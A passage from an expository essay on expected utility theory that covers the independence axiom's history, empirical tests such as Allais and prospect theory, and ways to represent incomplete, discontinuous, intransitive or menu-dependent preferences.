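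Mongin also carries out a step of this kind explicitly. He counts two items as equivalent if every function that respects mixing (every $f$ for which the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts) gives them the same number. He notes that this equivalence is compatible with mixing before he mixes the classes. Compatibility follows easily because the functions that define the equivalence respect mixing, but an agent's indifference is not guaranteed to be compatible with mixing.

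The book does contain an argument that could support the substitution rule. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stress that only one of the alternatives in a gamble can happen, so they can't complement each other. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, but nobody receives both prizes of a gamble. This supports the usual case for independence, which is that a part that two gambles share gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

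That is a good argument against one kind of interaction, but it is weaker when the agent values certainty. For her, a sure $2,900 has an appeal that it loses when it becomes one possible outcome of a gamble, even though she never receives two prizes together.

### The axioms that the authors questioned

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did ask whether their axioms had brought in expected values indirectly, and whether the axioms excluded a person who enjoys gambling for its own sake. They thought the last axiom, about mixing in two steps, came closest to excluding such a person. They still found it plausible, unless one used a much more refined psychology than economists had.

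That axiom merges the two steps only when the same ingredient appears in both. Suppose a gamble gives a 1/4 chance of \$3 and otherwise a lottery with a 1/3 chance of \$1 and a 2/3 chance of \$2. A second gamble swaps the \$1 and the \$3. Both give \$1, \$2 and \$3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, yet Mongin shows that axioms of the book's type allow us to treat them as different objects. The representation theorem still holds, so the agent must be indifferent between them, but this is now derived rather than assumed. Mongin doubts that the gain matters much in practice, since the same weak axioms don't even define a one-stage lottery with three different prizes.

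Von Neumann and Morgenstern also conceded that one may doubt completeness. They considered the mixing operation a safer assumption, on the grounds that anyone who can imagine two situations can imagine facing each with a given probability. This argument is convincing for lotteries, but mixing *utilities* requires that the agent's ranking of the gamble depend only on how she ranks its parts, which the argument doesn't show.

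The omission of independence matters because von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted each axiom to have an immediate intuitive meaning, so that readers could judge directly whether it was appropriate. Readers could not judge independence this way because it wasn't listed as an axiom.

### One class, two mixtures

Suppose someone is indifferent between \$2,900 for sure and an 80% chance of \$4,000, with nothing otherwise. She also prefers a 20% chance of \$4,000 to a 25% chance of \$2,900.

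The sure \$2,900 and the 80% chance of \$4,000 belong to one indifference class, which we can call $C$. Let us mix $C$ with "nothing", giving $C$ a weight of 1/4. If we pick the sure \$2,900 to stand for $C$, the result is a 25% chance of \$2,900. If we pick the 80% chance of \$4,000, the result is a 20% chance of \$4,000, since $\tfrac14 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. She strictly prefers the second result, so the two lie in different classes:

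$$\tfrac14 C + \tfrac34[\text{nothing}] = [25\%\text{ of }\$2{,}900] \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac14 C + \tfrac34[\text{nothing}] = [20\%\text{ of }\$4{,}000].$$

Mixing is a relation on her indifference classes but not a function, because the same two classes, mixed in the same proportion, can give two different results. Strictly speaking, she doesn't violate any axiom on the book's list, because the axioms presuppose a mixing operation on utilities that she doesn't have.

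In the modern version she violates independence, and no utility function on sums of money has expected values that rank lotteries as she does. If we set $u(0) = 0$, her indifference requires $u(2900) = 0.8\,u(4000)$. Dividing by four gives $0.25\,u(2900) = 0.2\,u(4000)$, so she would also have to be indifferent between the two long shots.

### She can still have a utility function on lotteries

As with the traveller who wants a guarantee, a single-valued function on lotteries can still represent her preferences. Give the three sums the values $s(0) = 0$, $s(2900) = 2/3$ and $s(4000) = 1$. Then score each lottery by a weighted average in which "nothing" counts double:

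$$V(L) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, g(x_i)\, s(x_i)}{\sum_i p_i\, g(x_i)}, \qquad g(0) = 2, \quad g(2900) = g(4000) = 1.$$

| Lottery | Top of the fraction | Bottom | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$2,900 for sure | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 80% chance of \$4,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2/3 |
| 25% chance of \$2,900 | 1/6 | 1.75 | about 0.095 |
| 20% chance of \$4,000 | 0.2 | 1.8 | about 0.111 |

$V$ gives every lottery over these sums exactly one number, and the numbers agree with her preferences in all four cases. It is also sensible in other cases, because it implies that she always prefers to move some probability from a smaller sum to a larger one.

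If we read the book's axioms as claims about lotteries, and replace the equation in the first one with "the agent ranks them equally", then an agent who ranks lotteries by $V$ satisfies all of them. Her ranking is complete and transitive. A mixture of two lotteries with different scores has a score strictly between theirs, which changes continuously with the proportions. The two axioms about how mixtures combine hold because they are facts about probabilities. But she doesn't rank lotteries by the expected utility of money, so the listed axioms don't yield the theorem unless we add the substitution rule.

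The table also shows why mixing fails for her. To score a mixture, we mix the tops and the bottoms of the fractions separately. The sure \$2,900 has the fraction $\tfrac{2/3}{1}$ and the 80% chance of \$4,000 has $\tfrac{0.8}{1.2}$. These fractions are equal, but mixing each with "nothing" gives different results. The rule "add the top and the bottom of the fraction" had the same fault, since it also gave different results for equal fractions.

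This agent has no function on sums of money whose expectation ranks her lotteries. If we try to measure one, the answer depends on which lotteries we use. If we set the utility of nothing to 0 and of \$4,000 to 1, then \$2,900 has a utility of 0.8, because $V$ ranks a sure \$2,900 level with an 80% chance of \$4,000. But $V$ also ranks a 25% chance of \$2,900 level with about a 17.4% chance of \$4,000, which puts the utility of \$2,900 at 0.174/0.25, or about 0.70. So \$2,900 has no well-defined utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, even though her function on lotteries is well-defined.

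$V$ belongs to the family of betweenness models, which Soo Hong Chew and Peter Fishburn developed in 1983. According to Fishburn and Wakker, these models keep independence only within each indifference class, so an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and a mixture of them. The rank-dependent models that John Quiggin started in 1982 keep independence only among lotteries that order their outcomes in the same way. Economists built most of these alternatives to describe how people choose rather than to advise them.

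### How the condition came to light

Economists and mathematicians noticed the gap in the late 1940s, when they saw that anyone who maximises expected utility must satisfy independence. Kenneth Arrow later recalled learning this from corridor conversations at the research organisation RAND. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Norman Dalkey may have been the first to understand where the book had put the independence condition. In a 1949 paper that few people noticed, he proposed that the book's utilities were indifference classes. He added that this reading strictly required a further axiom: if two objects have the same utility, so do the gambles formed by combining each with the same third object.

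The condition first appeared in print in 1950, in two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica*, though neither author claimed it as new. The economist Jacob Marschak, in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, made it the fourth of his postulates on rational choice, and defined utility as the quantity whose expectation a rational person maximises. He also regretted that the 1944 axioms started from indifference classes, since people actually compare lotteries. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* includes the substitution rule as its fifth assumption, and adds that one may replace an option with an equally desirable one in any ranking.

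In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed that conditions like the third axiom above, which ranks a mixture between its ingredients, were enough for expected utility without independence. $V$ is a counterexample. The economist Paul Samuelson convinced Savage by letter in 1950 that the claim was wrong. Savage in turn persuaded Samuelson that independence was a reasonable demand, at first by arguing that anyone who violated it could be exploited through bets. Samuelson later preferred an argument from the words "mutually exclusive", on which the 1944 book had also relied.

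In 1952 Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation that Dalkey had found, which was that the book applies mixing to indifference classes and so gets independence without listing it as an axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to their third edition in 1953 that their choice of "natural operations" already covered what they regarded as "the relevant substrate" of the independence axiom. Malinvaud's explanation supports their reply, since the axiom does follow from their choice of operations. But that choice was the assumption they needed to defend, and the body of the third edition still didn't mention independence.

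### What people choose

People began to doubt the condition almost as soon as it had a name. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented examples in which he claimed most people violate it. In one version, people prefer 100 million dollars for sure to a 98% chance of 500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by 100. Such cases are called "common ratio" cases because the ratio between the two chances is the same in both pairs.

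Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979), putting hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds to 95 people. In one choice, 80% of them took 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000, but in another, only 35% took a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000. So at least 45% chose the 3,000 in the first case and the 4,000 in the second. If one of these people would be indifferent between 2,900 for sure and the 80% chance of 4,000, she has the preferences that broke the mixing operation above. She would still prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 2,900, since she prefers it to a 25% chance of 3,000 and will like a 25% chance of 2,900 no better.

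The study's findings about people's choices have held up well. Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reported in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) that 94% of the items replicated, though some effects were smaller.

It is less certain that the choices reveal preferences that violate independence. Someone who maximises expected utility but makes random errors will make more of them in the second pair, where the gap between the two expected utilities is only a quarter as large. Such errors pull a group's answers towards an even split, and can reverse the majority if tastes within the group differ. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues asked 900 people online to state values for gambles as well as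 choose between them, and found no systematic common-ratio preference. The participants' choices still showed how noise can produce the familiar pattern.

The substitution rule is a claim about indifference, so valuations test it more directly than choices do. On this evidence, groups reliably switch between Kahneman and Tversky's two problems, but one person's switch is weak evidence that this person has no well-defined utility for 3,000 pounds.

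## What represents preferences that no single function fits?

When an agent breaks one of the four conditions, something other than a single utility function can still describe her preferences. The form of that description depends on which condition she breaks.

### One function that never contradicts her

Theorists have long doubted completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" whether the condition was appropriate or even convenient. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for rational agents.

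A traveller still likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. She prefers Bangkok to the 0.6 ticket (a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam), and the 0.75 ticket to Bangkok. She has no view on how Bangkok compares with the tickets in between.

Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, an agent with gaps like this still has a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L \succ M \Rightarrow EU(L) > EU(M), \qquad L \sim M \Rightarrow EU(L) = EU(M).$$

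A function that assigns 0 to Amsterdam, 0.7 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff does this for the traveller. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that such a function is useful because an agent who picks the lottery with the highest expected utility never picks one that she ranks below another on offer.

But the arrows run only one way. The function scores Bangkok above the 0.65 ticket, though she hasn't ranked the two. It would fit equally well a traveller with no gaps who ranks Bangkok level with the 0.7 ticket. We therefore can't work out from the function what she has left unranked. (Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, credits Aumann with representing incomplete preferences by sets of functions, but Aumann's theorem supplies only one.)

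### A set of functions

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published a two-way theorem in 2004. It supplies a set $U$ of utility functions such that, for all lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \succsim M \iff EU_u(L) \geq EU_u(M) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U,$$

where $EU_u$ is the expected utility calculated with $u$. Such a set exists if and only if the agent's preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and meet two further conditions. She must rank every lottery at least as high as itself, which completeness used to guarantee. Her preferences must also survive limits: if $L_n \succsim M_n$ at every step of two sequences that approach $L$ and $M$, then $L \succsim M$.

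Two functions are enough to represent the traveller's preferences. Both give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, but one gives Bangkok 0.6 and the other gives it 0.75. A coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff then has an expected utility of 0.8 under the first function and 0.875 under the second. So she prefers the toss to the 0.8 ticket, prefers the 0.9 ticket to the toss, and does not rank the toss against the 0.85 ticket.

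The proof is geometric. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) gives a version for finitely many outcomes and states of the world. Independence implies that the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the difference between them, which is the probability added to or taken from each outcome to turn one into the other. Such a change is called an improvement here if the agent ranks the result at least as high as the starting point. Scaling an improvement up or down gives another improvement, by independence. Adding two improvements gives a third, by transitivity, and a limit of improvements is an improvement, by continuity.

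A collection with these properties is a closed convex cone, a kind of wedge whose tip is "no change". We can cut any such wedge out of the whole space with flat boundaries through the tip. Each boundary corresponds to a utility function that gives every change on the wedge's side an expected gain of at least zero. So a change is an improvement exactly when all these functions give it an expected gain of at least zero.

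With three cities, the wedge lies in a plane and has two edges. One edge is swapping the 0.6 ticket for Bangkok, which requires $u(\text{Bangkok}) \geq 0.6$. The other is swapping Bangkok for the 0.75 ticket, which requires $u(\text{Bangkok}) \leq 0.75$. If the traveller's preferences were complete, then for every change, either it or its reverse would be an improvement. The wedge would then widen to half the plane, and its single straight boundary would determine one utility function.

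*Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) states that two sets of functions represent the same preferences exactly when they become the same set after we add all positive affine transformations of their functions, then all weighted averages of these, then all limits. We could therefore add a function that gives Bangkok 0.7 without changing the traveller's preferences, but replacing 0.75 with 0.72 would change them. Economists often call the functions an agent's "selves". The agent's preferences determine the extreme functions but not whether the set includes the ones in between, so the number of selves is partly our choice.

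The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that it holds for cases such as all sums of money between 0 and 100 dollars, with lotteries that can spread over the whole range. They left open whether it holds when each lottery has only finitely many prizes. Leonetti proves that it does if the outcomes can be listed in a sequence, but that otherwise some preferences meet the theorem's conditions and no set of utility functions represents them.

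McCarthy and colleagues find a similar boundary for mixture spaces, the general collections of mixable objects that Mongin discussed. A weaker continuity condition is enough if the space has countably many dimensions, but every space with uncountably many dimensions contains a counterexample. A condition called countable domination rules out the counterexamples. It requires a sequence of ranked pairs such that the difference in value within any ranked pair is at most a finite multiple of the difference within some pair in the sequence. They also warn that independence doesn't suit every mixture space, since few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it.

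### Several functions are not several numbers

Saying that an agent with a set of utility functions gives each outcome several utilities leaves something out, as the following example shows. Both functions give the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 4, so all the numbers are on the same scale.

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | 4 |
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
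| Worst | 0 | 0 |

A scores higher than B under both functions, so the agent prefers A. If we forget which number came from which function, we have only {1, 3} for A and {0, 2} for B. These lists alone don't show that the agent prefers A, because B's 2 is higher than A's 1 and could have come from the same function.

A second agent might have functions that give A the same scores as before but give B a 2 under the first and a 0 under the second. The two functions now rank A and B differently, so this agent has no ranking of the two. The lists are still {1, 3} and {0, 2}. Since both agents have the same lists but different preferences, the lists can't represent either agent's preferences.

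Each utility function in a set gives an outcome exactly one number. The set is therefore different from a relation containing the pairs (A, 1), (A, 3), (B, 0) and (B, 2), which is not a function because it gives A and B two numbers each. We can combine the set's members into a single function that lists their scores in order, so that A gets (1, 3) and B gets (0, 2). One outcome then ranks at least as high as another if it scores at least as high in every position. Von Neumann and Morgenstern anticipated that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional concept of utility".

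Ordered lists also distinguish missing comparisons from ties. Suppose an outcome C has the scores (2, 1). The first agent prefers A to B but does not rank C against either. If C were tied with both, A and B would be tied with each other, which contradicts her preference for A.

### Functions that miss a strict preference

The first agent strictly prefers B to the worst outcome, because B scores higher under one function and no lower under the other. But the first function gives both outcomes 0. Someone who followed that function alone might pick the worst outcome when B was available, which the agent would never do. Evren objects to the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok because it allows functions like this one, which don't respect every strict preference.

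Evren's alternative makes a strict preference require a higher score under every function, and indifference require equal scores under every function. Whatever scores highest under any one function is then something the agent might choose. But the agent no longer ranks B against the worst outcome, even though neither function scores the worst outcome higher. That seems a serious drawback if the functions are supposed to capture everything the agent cares about. Evren accepts it because he wants a convenient tool for finding an agent's possible choices.

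*A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno 2017) shows that the set in the original theorem can be chosen so that every function in it respects strict preferences. This is consistent with Evren's proof that no compact set has this property unless the preferences are complete or the agent is indifferent wherever she has a ranking. A compact set must contain its own limits, and Gorno's set need not. In the example, we can replace the two functions with all weighted averages that give both of them some weight. Every average scores B above the worst outcome. Together the averages produce the original ranking, because they come as close as we like to the two functions we left out.

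### Intervals

Some theories give each option a range of numbers. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed a representation by utility intervals in 2008. Under the simplest rule, an agent prefers one option to another if and only if the first option's whole interval lies above the second's. The intervals for A (1 to 3) and B (0 to 2) overlap, so an agent following this rule would not prefer A to B.

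Intervals also conflict with independence. Suppose $P$ is worth exactly 3, $Q$ exactly 2, and $R$ anything from 0 to 4. The agent prefers $P$ to $Q$. If we average the endpoints, an equal mixture of $P$ and $R$ is worth 1.5 to 3.5, and an equal mixture of $Q$ and $R$ is worth 1 to 3. These intervals overlap, so the agent no longer prefers the first mixture to the second. Evren notes that this typically happens when the shared lottery makes up most of the mixture. With a set of functions, each function gives $R$ a single value, which adds the same amount to both mixtures and cancels when they are compared.

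We can still calculate intervals from a set of functions. Nau defines "the expected utility is at least 0.6" to mean that the agent prefers the option to the 0.6 ticket or is indifferent between them, and defines upper bounds in the same way, so Bangkok's utility lies between 0.6 and 0.75. These bounds are well-defined, but they summarize the set, and for A and B the summary omits a preference.

### The part of a ranking that survives mixing

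Sets of functions also help represent the preferences of agents who break independence. One such agent is the earlier gambler who ranks lotteries by the weighted average $V$. That gambler's utility for \$2,900 came out as 0.8 or about 0.70, depending on which lotteries we used to measure it.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Supplement to "Caution and Reference Effects"*, isolate the comparisons that no mixing can upset. They define a new relation in which $L$ ranks at least as high as $M$ if

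$$\lambda L + (1-\lambda)N \succsim \lambda M + (1-\lambda)N \quad \text{for every lottery } N \text{ and every } \lambda \text{ in } (0,1].$$

This relation satisfies independence but usually has gaps, and they represent it by a set of utility functions.

We can work out the set for the gambler. Her $V(L)$ is at least some number $v$ exactly when

$$\sum_i p_i\, g(x_i)\,[s(x_i) - v] \geq 0.$$

For a fixed $v$, the left side is an ordinary expected utility. If we rescale it so that winning nothing has utility 0 and \$4,000 has utility 1, then \$2,900 has utility $(\tfrac23 + v)/(1+v)$. This rises from 2/3 to 5/6 as $v$ goes from 0 to 1, a range that includes both earlier measurements. Since 84% is above this range, she prefers an 84% chance of \$4,000 to a sure \$2,900, and mixing both with the same third lottery never changes that preference. Such mixing can, however, break her indifference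 between \$2,900 and the 80% chance. She can compare any two lotteries, but only part of her ranking behaves like expected utility.

### Lists that work like a dictionary

An agent without continuity can have perfectly complete preferences. One earlier traveller preferred Cardiff to Bangkok, but would not accept any risk of Amsterdam in exchange for Bangkok. No real number could serve as her utility for Bangkok. Two numbers in order can do the job:

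$$U(L) = (-\text{chance of Amsterdam},\ \text{chance of Cardiff}).$$

We compare the first numbers, and look at the second only if the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. A utility compared this way is called *lexicographic*. Bangkok gets (0, 0). The 0.999 ticket gets (−0.001, 0.999), which ranks lower despite its higher second number. Each lottery has exactly one list, and the list of a mixture is the average of the lists of its parts, so $U$ is a well-defined function with the usual expected-utility form, except that its values are lists instead of single numbers.

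Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, credit Hausner and Wendel with working out in 1952 what remains of the theorem without the continuity axiom. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, derives a simpler version directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. In Herzberg's version, outcomes fall into levels, and even the slightest chance of a higher-level outcome outranks everything on the levels below. Pascal's wager is the standard example, with salvation on the upper level and worldly goods on the lower.

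Herzberg also turns the lists into single values by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large ones. If $I$ is a positive infinite number, the traveller's utilities can be $-I$ for Amsterdam, 0 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. An agent who breaks continuity can therefore have one number for each outcome if utilities don't have to be real numbers.

A set of utility functions and a lexicographic list of them both give each option a list of numbers, but the rules for comparing those lists differ. Requiring agreement in every place leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unranked, while the dictionary rule ranks (1, 0) higher because its first number is larger.

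### A score for each pair

Transitivity can fail for ordinary reasons. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A student who chooses whichever partner is better on two of the three qualities will choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

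Fishburn takes this case from May and argues that reasonable people sometimes hold cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. Most decision theorists disagree. If Fishburn is right, no function that scores options separately can represent such people. He therefore uses a function $\phi$ of two arguments, which Germain Kreweras had first described in 1961. The agent prefers $L$ to $M$ when $\phi(L, M) > 0$. Swapping the arguments reverses the sign, so $\phi(L,M) = -\phi(M,L)$. For lotteries, we average over all pairings of their outcomes:

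$$\phi(L, M) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, \phi(x_i, y_j).$$

If $\phi(x,y) = u(x) - u(y)$ for some function $u$, the formula reduces to $EU(L) - EU(M)$, and an ordinary utility function represents the preferences.

Suppose a traveller prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam, with a score of 1 for each preference. Now give her an equal chance of Cardiff on both sides, so that she chooses between a coin toss for Amsterdam or Cardiff and one for Bangkok or Cardiff. The score of the first against the second is

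$$\tfrac14[\phi(A,B) + \phi(A,C) + \phi(C,B) + \phi(C,C)] = \tfrac14[1 - 1 - 1 + 0] = -\tfrac14.$$

She prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, but her preference reverses when each is mixed with the same chance of Cardiff, which violates independence. Hara and colleagues point out that an agent who fits Fishburn's theory and satisfies independence must also be transitive, so an intransitive agent who fits the theory must violate independence.

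Another of Fishburn's examples has four equally likely states of the world. One option pays \$10,000, \$9,000, \$8,000 and \$7,000 in the four states. A second pays \$9,000, \$8,000, \$7,000 and \$10,000, and two more continue the rotation. Each option pays more than the next in three of the four states, and the last pays more than the first in three. An agent who prefers whichever of two options pays more in most states therefore has cyclic preferences. But all four options are the same lottery in the theorem's sense, because they give the same four sums with the same probabilities.

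In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, these two options are the same lottery, so no agent can prefer one to the other. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) handles such cases by applying $\phi$ in each state and averaging over the states. If the larger sum scores 1 and the smaller scores −1, the first option scores $\tfrac34 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ against the second.

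### Coalitions of functions

An agent can also have cyclic preferences and still satisfy the independence axiom. For example, a traveller might judge cities by their museums, cost and distance from home, and prefer whichever of two cities is better on at least two of these criteria.

| City | Museums | Cheapness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cardiff | 0 | 1 | 2 |

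Her preferences form the same cycle as before. Amsterdam beats Bangkok on museums and closeness, and it still does after we mix each with the same chance of Cardiff, because Cardiff adds the same amount to both expected scores.

Hara and colleagues represent preferences like these by coalitions, which are sets of utility functions. The agent ranks $L$ at least as high as $M$ exactly when every coalition contains some function that gives $L$ at least as much expected utility as $M$. For this traveller, each pair of columns in the table forms a coalition. She doesn't rank Bangkok as high as Amsterdam, because both functions in the coalition of museums and closeness give Bangkok less utility.

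If every coalition has a single member, every function must agree, which is the rule of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. If there is only one coalition, it is enough for any one function to agree. This second rule can represent someone who insists that Bangkok is level with both the 0.6 ticket and the 0.7 ticket, which contradicted the four conditions earlier. Her single coalition contains one function that gives Bangkok 0.6 and another that gives it 0.7. She then ranks Bangkok level with both tickets and with everything between them, yet prefers the 0.7 ticket to the 0.6 ticket. Her preferences are complete and satisfy independence and continuity, and only her indifference fails to be transitive.

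Hara and colleagues give a similar example with money. One function values a sum at its amount and the other at the amount squared. The agent is indifferent between \$50 and a coin toss for \$100 or nothing, and between the toss and \$60, but prefers \$60 to \$50.

So a set of functions doesn't determine an agent's preferences until we add a rule for using it. If the functions give Bangkok 0.6 and 0.7, an agent who requires them all to agree has no ranking of Bangkok against the 0.65 ticket. An agent who needs only one of them is indifferent. Either agent might choose either option, so one choice between the two wouldn't tell us which agent we had met. (Whether others can exploit the gaps or cycles is a separate matter, which belongs to the debate about capable artificial agents.)

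Hara and colleagues prove that any preference relation has a coalitional representation if it satisfies independence and ranks each lottery at least as high as itself. If the preferences are complete, we can choose the coalitions so that any two share a function. If they are also continuous and have no strict cycles, we can choose coalitions that all share a function. Leonetti proves the basic theorem for outcome sets of any size, if each lottery has finitely many prizes. Because the basic theorem assumes so little, an agent's having a coalitional representation implies little more than that her preferences satisfy independence.

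### What each representation measures

Every representation here consists of single-valued functions, but they differ in what the functions apply to and what values they take.

| What the agent lacks | What represents her preferences | What it assigns |
|---|---|---|
| completeness | a set of functions | one number to each outcome under each function, or one ordered list in all |
| continuity | a lexicographic function | one ordered list to each outcome |
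| transitivity and independence | Fishburn's $\phi$ | one number to each pair of outcomes |
| possibly everything except independence | coalitions of functions | one number to each outcome under each function, with a rule for combining the functions |

Aryal suggests treating the whole collection of admissible functions as the agent's "utility". That collection is well-defined, since we no longer choose which functions to include. But it doesn't give a single number for how much the agent values Bangkok.

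A set of utility functions often gives a partial answer to how two differences in utility compare. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0, Cardiff has utility 1, and Bangkok's utility is between 0.6 and 0.75. Then the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is between 1.5 and 3 times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. So we know the first step is larger, but not exactly how much larger.

For the traveller who refuses any risk of Amsterdam, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is larger than any finite multiple of the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff. The second number in Amsterdam's list is arbitrary. We could change the list from (−1, 0) to (−1, 5), average as before, and every comparison between lotteries would stay the same. Second numbers matter only when two lotteries give equal chances of Amsterdam, and then the change adds the same amount to both averages.

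Fishburn's $\phi$ measures strength of preference between two options. It is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, so the ratio of two strengths is meaningful. If $\phi(A,B)$ is twice $\phi(B,C)$, the agent is indifferent between $B$ and a lottery with a one-third chance of $A$ and a two-thirds chance of $C$. But these strengths need not be differences between values assigned to each option. In the cycle of three cities, the traveller prefers each city to the next with strength 1, so the strengths around the cycle sum to 3, whereas differences in value would sum to 0.

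Asking for prices doesn't avoid these difficulties, because an agent's prices can rank bets differently from her preferences. In experiments that began with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in 1968, many people preferred a bet with a high chance of a small sum to a bet with a low chance of a large one, but demanded a higher price for the second. Some economists blame violations of independence, while other experiments suggest a more fundamental cause. Hara and colleagues construct an agent who behaves this way while satisfying completeness, continuity and independence, and who has no strict cycles. Her strict preferences can't be transitive. If they were, she would prefer any sum she preferred to the first bet to the second bet as well, so she couldn't demand less for the first. She has exactly one minimum selling price for each bet, so her price is a well-defined function on lotteries,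 in dollars, but it ranks these two bets in the opposite order to her preferences.

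## What if the same outcome is worth more in one situation than in another?

A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely leaves it. If there had been two, she would have taken one. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen used this kind of case to argue that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing something about their objectives, values or norms.

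Suppose we assign utilities to only two outcomes, "an apple" and "no apple". The guest declines the apple when the basket holds one, which requires $u(\text{no apple}) > u(\text{apple})$, but takes one when it holds two, which requires the reverse. No function satisfies both. Equal utilities would permit either choice, but they would wrongly imply that the guest is indifferent, when in fact the guest would be ashamed to take the last apple and sorry to miss out when there was one to spare.

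Sets of functions, coalitions and the other substitutes for a single function don't help here, because each describes a fixed relation between pairs of options. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, explain why no such relation can work. If an agent always picks whatever ranks at least as high as everything else on offer, then an option she picks from a large menu must still be one of her picks after we remove some of the others. The guest violates this contraction property, because removing one apple from the basket makes her refuse the other.

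The obvious remedy is to refine the outcomes, which means describing them in more detail so that what looked like one outcome becomes several:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| an apple, with another left in the basket | 2 |
| no apple | 1 |
| the last apple | 0 |

Each outcome now has exactly one number, and the guest picks the outcome with the highest number from either basket. "An apple" no longer counts as an outcome, so the theory doesn't have to give it a value that changes with the situation.

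### Menus, histories and frames

Some cases of this kind can be explained without new values. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea at a distant acquaintance's house, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, point out that the longer menu gives her information about the house. Suppose tea in a house without cocaine has utility 1, staying at home 0.5, and tea in a house with cocaine 0. If she first thinks there is a 10% chance of cocaine in the house, accepting is worth 0.9. Once cocaine is on offer, accepting is worth 0. Ordinary expected-utility reasoning explains her choices by a change in her probabilities, with her utilities held fixed.

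The polite guest learns nothing from the second apple that changes what an apple is like. For her, the menu has to enter the description of the outcome, and the same method works for any agent whose choices depend on the menu. Replace each option $x$ with the pair $(x, S)$, meaning "$x$, chosen from the menu $S$", and define

$$u(x, S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent picks } x \text{ from } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

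This fits every possible pattern of choice from menus. The contraction property also holds, but only because no two menus share an outcome, which leaves no choices to compare across menus.

We can put anything into the pair in the same way. An agent may care about what happened earlier, or about who made the choice, as Sen (1997) emphasises in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. The guest might happily eat the last apple if her host put it on her plate. The pair can even include a frame, which Salant and Rubinstein define as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects behaviour. Their examples include the order of names on a ballot and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. Someone who votes for whoever is listed first has a well-defined utility function on outcomes such as "Jones wins, after I voted for her at the top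 of the ballot".

Refining also affects choices that seem to break independence. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a version of Allais's example in which an urn holds 100 numbered balls and the prizes are in millions of francs:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to prefer A to B and D to C. No utility function on sums of money allows both preferences, because the two choices differ only in the last column, where A matches B and C matches D. But someone who picks B and draws ball 11 has given up a certain 100 million, so perhaps her outcome is "nothing, with regret". If that outcome has utility −1, plain nothing 0, 100 million 0.9 and 500 million 1, then A has expected utility 0.9 and B 0.891, while C has 0.099 and D 0.1, which gives both of the preferences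 Allais thought reasonable.

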